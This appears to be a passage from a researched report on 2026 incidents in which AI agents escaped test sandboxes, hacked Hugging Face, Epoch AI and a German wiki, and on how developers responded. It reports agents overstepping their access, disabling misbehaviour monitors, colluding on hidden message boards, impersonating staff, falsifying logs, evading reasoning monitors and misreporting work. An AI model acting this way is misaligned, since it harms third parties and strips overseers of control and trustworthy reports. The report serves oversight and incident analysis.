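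The first search also missed some runs. While preparing records for METR in August, Anthropic found another set of tests with internet access, which included a fourth incident. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The count was now seven runs, or one in 69 million. This rate is almost 3,000 times lower than the first figure, although Claude's behaviour had not changed. The larger search is good evidence that Anthropic has not overlooked many serious cases, but the rate depends almost entirely on which records are included in the total.

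A rate of one in 23,500 would also not reassure a developer that runs tests on a large scale. At that rate, ten million runs would produce about 425 attacks, and a single run put harmful software on 15 systems.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it believed its surroundings were simulated. After further study, Anthropic concluded that Claude had been reckless and had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company now thinks it trusted the model's statements about its own beliefs too much. METR has an agreement to investigate all four incidents, with access to employees and to records from outside the period when they happened.

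### Google and Meta

One outside partner built all the tests in which Anthropic's incidents happened. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, traces breaches by models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to a single issue in its tests. Irregular informed the four companies in late July, and they disclosed the breaches separately over the following weeks, with Google last. The OpenAI breach in this group is separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which came out of OpenAI's own tests.

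The companies' cases therefore don't count as four independent failures. If one supplier's mistake reaches every customer, the number of customers affected is weak evidence of how often such mistakes occur. The cases do show that competing companies can share a weakness if they hire the same outside tester.

Meta acknowledged in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a test in May, Google's Gemini model got into the websites of three real companies. Google says the model mistook them for part of the exercise. Google disclosed this only when the Wall Street Journal approached it, and the story came out in September.

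Google called the episode a case of "mistaken identity" and did not regard it as misalignment. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, the company's vice president of security engineering, who said the model stopped in all three instances and had acted appropriately. She may be right, but Anthropic's research model also stopped in its original run and then usually carried on in the replays, so Gemini's three stops may have been partly luck.

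### OpenAI's autumn

*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI improved its sandboxes after July, but that on 20 September a wrong setting still let a model in training reach the outside. *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (Rao, 2026) describes a failure of monitoring rather than containment, which the company disclosed in October. Agents had disabled an internal system for detecting misbehaviour.

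Independent researchers uncovered another case. In September, they published about 18,000 posts that AI agents had left on a little-used German wiki. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. In collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the researchers' best guess is that the agents had a timed task of looking things up on the web and were supposed to be able to read websites but not write to them. The agents found a way to write anyway, and used the wiki to share answers and advice on getting around their restrictions.

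The wiki had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. A moderator noticed the agents in June and began deleting their messages, and the agents responded by making backup pages, according to SiliconANGLE. Activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI's staff apparently found out. The public learned of it months later, and volunteers soon found other sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* also lists attacks on a gym's booking website and an Australian government health site. None of these later cases caused significant damage.

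California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the Hugging Face attack one of at least 80 cyber incidents. His office says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents that many times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about the incidents. According to Inc. Russia, the state alleges that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations, that some incidents involved employees' personal data, and that most had never been made public.

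OpenAI responded that it had investigated extensively and openly, had notified the affected organisations, and was being singled out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested the allegations. For now, the figure of 80 comes from the state's account of what OpenAI told it, and it could cover anything from a single stray request to a break-in lasting several days.

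### The experiment that reached Epoch AI

In October, a test of whether agents would break rules ended up harming an organisation that had not agreed to take part. Trajectory Labs, a research company, asked agents to retrieve the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. The problems supposedly belonged to FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, running with its usual safeguards, though Epoch AI has not independently confirmed this.

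On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' credentials and private test records. Epoch AI noticed and set up a decoy and a hotline through which the agents could write to its staff. In three hours, the agents sent 36,411 requests to the decoy, more than three a second, and 487 messages to the staff. Some of the agents claimed to be Epoch AI employees. Trajectory Labs discovered what had happened when it read the agents' records, and told Epoch AI the next morning.

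The two organisations agreed to continue with a copy of the website. On 23 October, some agents recognised that it was a copy and got past Trajectory Labs' barriers to reach the real site. Trajectory Labs added more barriers, and agents got past those too. From 26 October, Epoch AI consented to further experiments with internet access, and its live site received another 65,000 requests. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs has admitted shortcomings in its procedures. Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*.

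Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that no private data was lost. The case is still useful because Trajectory Labs deliberately gave the agents an impossible task, whereas OpenAI had to work out after its July incident that unsolvable tasks had pushed its agents towards the boundary. Trajectory Labs got similar behaviour, including a message board in a shared store of software packages, from what it says was another company's model. The agents had orders never to stop, so the experiment can't show how they would treat an impossible task under ordinary instructions.

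### Sorting the cases by cause

The failures had three causes: agents exploited a software flaw, somebody left an opening by mistake, or agents misused access they were allowed to have.

| Cause | Case | Who noticed first | Time until the developer or tester understood or acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw exploited | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 9 days from the start of the break-in |
| Opening left by mistake | Anthropic's four incidents | Anthropic, in old records | Up to about 7 months |
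| Opening left by mistake | Google's test in May | Irregular told Google in late July | Roughly 2 months |
| Opening left by mistake | OpenAI's escape of 20 September | OpenAI, from an alert | At least 2½ hours |
| Open access misused | The German wiki | A moderator of the wiki | Weeks |
| Open access misused | Epoch AI, 20 October | Epoch AI | The next morning |

AISI's hacking challenges of July also belong in the last group, because the agents had internet access and used it against real targets.

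Each cause calls for a different remedy. Developers can deal with software flaws by connecting fewer services to the sandbox and adding independent layers. They can find wrong settings by testing the boundary before every run. These measures don't help when agents misuse access they need for their work, so developers then have to limit what the agents can do with that access, watch them closely or train them to behave better.

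The categories overlap. In the Hugging Face case, agents exploited several previously unknown flaws, but they created their first message board without exploiting any, because OpenAI had given them all the same login for the package store. The Epoch AI case began as misuse of open access and three days later became a search for gaps in the barriers. Sorting by cause is still useful because it shows that fixing software flaws alone would not have prevented most of these cases.

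In the Hugging Face, wiki and Epoch AI cases, the victims were the first to notice. It was easier for them because an intruder stands out more on a quiet website than among thousands of agents in a hacking test. But relying on victims to notice is a poor way to contain an AI, because it works only when they are watching.

### Ordinary mistakes or unusually capable agents?

Much of the record supports the security professionals who saw little new in these events. Shared logins, wrong settings and alarms that staff explain away were all familiar problems before AI agents existed. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* relays a Reuters report in which five people familiar with OpenAI describe years of internal security warnings, some of which reached executives and the board. They say that researchers often changed internal testing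 tools without rigorously checking each change for security. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

Other researchers ask why the same mistakes did so much damage. A capable agent can do harm simply by persisting with its task. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, or roughly three a minute. Most of them failed, but together they gradually opened a way in, according to Fortune (2026). Few human intruders would keep up that pace for four days. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

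Finding flaws has also become cheap. In November, OpenAI described a set of agents that had produced 948 working ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a Linux computer, at an average cost of $1,279 each. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* reports the company's conclusion that a well-resourced attacker with a limited account on a computer without the latest updates effectively has full control. Such agents could probably turn a small mistake in their sandbox into a serious breach.

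The two explanations are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest. Anthropic's models could not have attacked anyone without the open connection, but a conventional test program would not have used it. The evidence for ordinary error is strongest in the tests Irregular ran, where one mistake explains several breaches. Capability matters more at Hugging Face, where agents found flaws the software's developers had not known about. OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026).

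The practical disagreement is about what developers should do next. A company can fix its settings and continue to train more capable models if the problem is ordinary carelessness. But if capability turns small errors into breaches, the company can tolerate fewer errors with each new model. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

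### The cases nobody writes up

Companies seldom publish a report when a sandbox works. For every case in this section, there may be thousands of runs in which an agent looked for a way out and found none, or millions in which it never looked. One entry in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a collection of reports on agents' activity on the public internet, is a rare exception. It describes agents that tried to get past the restrictions on a US government website during benchmark runs, with no sign that any succeeded. Without many more such reports, nobody can calculate how often containment holds.

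Adding up the published failures doesn't give a rate either, because companies count incidents differently. Anthropic treats four runs against the same target as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face also counts as one, although it involved about 700 agents. So California's figure of 80 could represent more misbehaviour than it appears to, or much less.

Most of the accounts also come from the companies whose boundaries failed. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They state that the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their wording. A reader on LessWrong blamed OpenAI for setting such terms and asked for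 the kind of access that official plane crash investigators have.

Even the raw records may be unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts by making it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI, in its report of the same day, said that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its monitors see. The investigators also had so much material that they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

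Outsiders who work without a company's help have the opposite problem. The researchers who found the German wiki could publish nearly everything the agents wrote there, but they couldn't see the agents' reasoning or confirm their task. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. OpenAI has since begun a pilot programme that gives METR and three other organisations access to some of its internal systems, though the company can still withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

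## What developers do with a system that has misbehaved

Once a developer knows that its agents have broken out, it has to decide what to do with the model behind them. The crews in the stories mostly chose between imprisonment and ejection through an airlock, but a developer has at least six options, listed here roughly from mildest to most drastic.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves possible |
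|---|---|---|
| Stopping a run | The agents now at work | A new run of the same model, and anything the agents left on other systems |
| Cutting access | Use by certain people or for certain tasks | Use by everyone who still has permission |
| Quarantining weights | Running any copy the developer has found | Missed copies, related models, a later decision to restart |
| Pausing training | New abilities and new bad habits | Use of the models that already exist |
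| Withholding release | Use by customers | Use inside the company, and a successor built on the same base |
| Deleting weights | Running that model again, if no copy survives | Training a similar model with the same data and methods |

### Stopping a run

Stopping a run ends the agents' processes but doesn't undo what they did. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. The staff also blocked ExploitGym, the hacking test, from running.

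Material that earlier agents left behind had already caused harm. On 19 July, agents running on a second unreleased model found it and used it to regain administrator access. Shutting down only the model that drove the attack on Hugging Face would not have prevented this, because agents on the second model could still have used the material.

In August, OpenAI set a time limit for deciding whether to pause worrying activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its monitoring tools should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are required to pause the activity.

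The rule now makes doubt a reason to stop a run. On 27 June, staff let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The two half-hours add up to an hour, in which agents working at the pace Hugging Face recorded could take about 180 actions. But the agents it recorded needed almost 13 hours to gain administrator access in several parts of its systems. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

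If responders may dismiss an alert as a false alarm because hacking is the purpose of the test, the new rule would not have stopped the June run. The rule also works only if people follow it. On 20 September, a run continued for about two and a half hours after someone began reviewing the alert, though the limit was 30 minutes.

### Cutting access

A developer that still wants to use a model can restrict who uses it and for what. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks, which a limited group of employees had been using. The model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access. The company turned the failures into new tests, did more alignment work and added monitoring that follows a whole run, then restored limited access.

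After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then decided task by task what could resume. Safety and alignment research moved to new environments first.

Restricting access makes sense if a model behaves badly only in some settings. OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol even though it also took part in the attack. The agents in the attack had run without the commercial product's safeguards. In a test OpenAI built later, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less frequent.

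That is a large reduction, though OpenAI measured it on its own test. The number of remaining attacks also depends on the starting rate. If a model attacked infrastructure in one run out of ten, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 1,000 attacks in a million runs.

### Quarantining the weights

OpenAI took stricter measures with the research model that drove the attack. By 23 July it had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked their weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model and models derived from it. It moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed the copies it found in their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

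On 29 July, six days after the lockdown, OpenAI found another version from the same family and shut that down too. Developers save a model many times during training, and each saved version, called a checkpoint, can run on its own. Suppose a family has 50 checkpoints and a search has a 99 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance of missing at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

Even a search that is very likely to find any given copy of a system can easily miss one when there are many. Keeping a complete register of checkpoints from the start of training would help more than searching more carefully afterwards.

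A quarantined model is easier to guard than the prisoners in the stories. AGIMUS keeps talking from its shelf, and Ava has days to win Caleb over, but a model that isn't running can't plead with anyone or look for a way out. The pressure to release it comes from people who want its abilities, as it did when Joker freed EDI. OpenAI's technical report allows models to return to use one task at a time, with limits on their network access and instructions, and with monitoring and review.

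Quarantining one model also doesn't change what other models have learned from the same training. During one of the runs that produced the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the scoring sometimes rewarded them for it. Another model trained on the same faulty tasks could pick up the same habits.

Developers use models to write training data and grade other models' work, so a misbehaving model may have indirectly shaped its successors before anyone noticed. OpenAI has since proposed that developers track all such uses so they can remove the effects, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Without those records, a company can lock away a model and keep training others on what it wrote.

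### Pausing training

The pauses of 2026 mostly concerned reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt shapes its later behaviour. That summer, OpenAI stopped this work for two weeks on the models it intended to release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned run and many tasks involving Astra or hacking were still on hold. The large run restarted on 28 August.

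The second pause followed the escape of 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its leading models on 1 October, after repairing flaws and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems. A pause gives engineers time to make such repairs, but it doesn't change how a model already behaves. The company also decides when to end the pause, and it loses money until it does.

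OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous abilities, applies even if there has been no incident. If a model reaches the level OpenAI calls Critical, the framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Further development must also stop until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026). In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help.

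Astra was the first model at the Critical level. By late October OpenAI was selling another, GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheap model suited to jobs like copying invoices into accounting software. Terra has the protections that OpenAI built for Astra. But an ability that helped justify a pause in August was on general sale about two months later, so the Critical label alone doesn't delay a model's release for long.

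On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's early training from November to January. The pause is still in effect in December. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei described the six-week delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and build computer systems that better protect model weights from theft.

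Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. The wait gives staff a chance to notice misbehaviour before the model can affect later ones. Earlier in November, the company said it had temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

### Safety cases

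On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to justify a training run before starting or continuing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* borrows the safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting.

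OpenAI's approach combines alignment training, containment and monitoring. For containment, the developer has to protect the sandbox and the computers that host it, then attack them repeatedly with versions of the model in training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the tests should include every service the model could reach. The developer should also store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.

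*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes how the company checks the safety argument for a training run. Someone other than the argument's author looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the argument, and any of them can veto the run. If a new security flaw undermines the argument, the company pauses every run that relied on it.

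*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. A safety case is harder to write for training than for a finished product. An aircraft stays much the same after inspection, but a training run is meant to change the model. Evidence that a sandbox can hold the model in the first week of training may be out of date by the fourth. OpenAI accepts that it can't yet match the rigour of aviation and calls safety cases an "aspirational north star".

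The proposal also applies only to reinforcement learning, not to models deployed inside or outside the company. Agents attacked Hugging Face during tests of hacking skill, so a safety case limited to training might not have covered them. The reviewers with a veto all work for the developer, although the proposal gives auditors enough access to check the argument.

OpenAI restarted its training three days after publishing the proposal, while it was still putting the guidelines into practice, so the restart is weak evidence of how they work. By 18 November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release.

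### Withholding a release

OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in internal tests. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, named two ways it was worse than GPT-6 Astra. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

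These behaviors make a model hard to contain, and OpenAI acted on them before any customer used the model. The company said GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate case from the models whose training it had paused.

After cancelling the release, OpenAI kept the underlying model, hoping to train it further and build later versions from it. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after news of the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the new release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while the two companies were competing hard for business customers. OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

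According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The delay may have fixed much of what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, but honest reporting was still a weakness.

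Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that certain unreleased models might never reach the public. Exame, which summarises their accounts, reports that neither company has decided to withhold the whole next generation of models. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the risk; the model that drove the Hugging Face attack was never available to customers.

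In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for making it. Existing law, at least as OpenAI applies it, covers internal models less clearly than those on sale. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models regulated by California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act. Its procedures for assessing and reducing risk apply to models released outside the company, but they apply to internal models only in some cases, when the risk comes from the model getting around oversight. A research model that escapes its sandbox seems to fit that exception, but the wording leaves OpenAI room to decide.

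### Keeping the model or deleting it

According to OpenAI, its first response to the Hugging Face attack included locking up the research model's weights rather than destroying them. The best reason to keep such a model is that some questions can be answered only by running it again. When Anthropic replayed one of its incidents, the model that had originally stopped its attack usually carried on. If Anthropic had deleted the weights, it might still believe the model could be relied on to stop.

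OpenAI's September proposal calls for experiments of this kind after any serious incident. Researchers would rerun the model from chosen points, or leave out parts of its training to find which part caused the behaviour. They could also use the model to test a new sandbox, since it is known to be good at escaping.

The weights may also matter as evidence. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked the company to preserve internal documents, according to Axios. A developer that deleted the model during an investigation would look as if it had something to hide.

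One argument for deleting the model is that every other measure can be reversed. Thieves could steal the stored weights and run the model without any safeguards. An employee could start a forgotten copy by mistake. New managers under pressure from a competitor could decide that the old worries were exaggerated and restart the model, possibly without anyone outside the company finding out. Studying the model is also risky, because each experiment requires running it in a sandbox that might have a flaw.

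However, deleting a model achieves less if the developer keeps the data and methods that produced it. The developer could then train a similar model, perhaps without knowing which part of the training to avoid. Deletion also matters less once many organisations have models with the same dangerous abilities, and OpenAI expects other developers' models, including some that anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon.

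The argument for keeping a model like OpenAI's is stronger while investigators still have questions they can answer only by studying it. That justifies keeping one encrypted copy, which no single employee can unlock, on hardware with no network connection, but not the duplicates or the derived models that nobody is studying. The developer could also set a date for deleting the last copy unless someone outside the team that built the model agrees that there is still something to learn from it.
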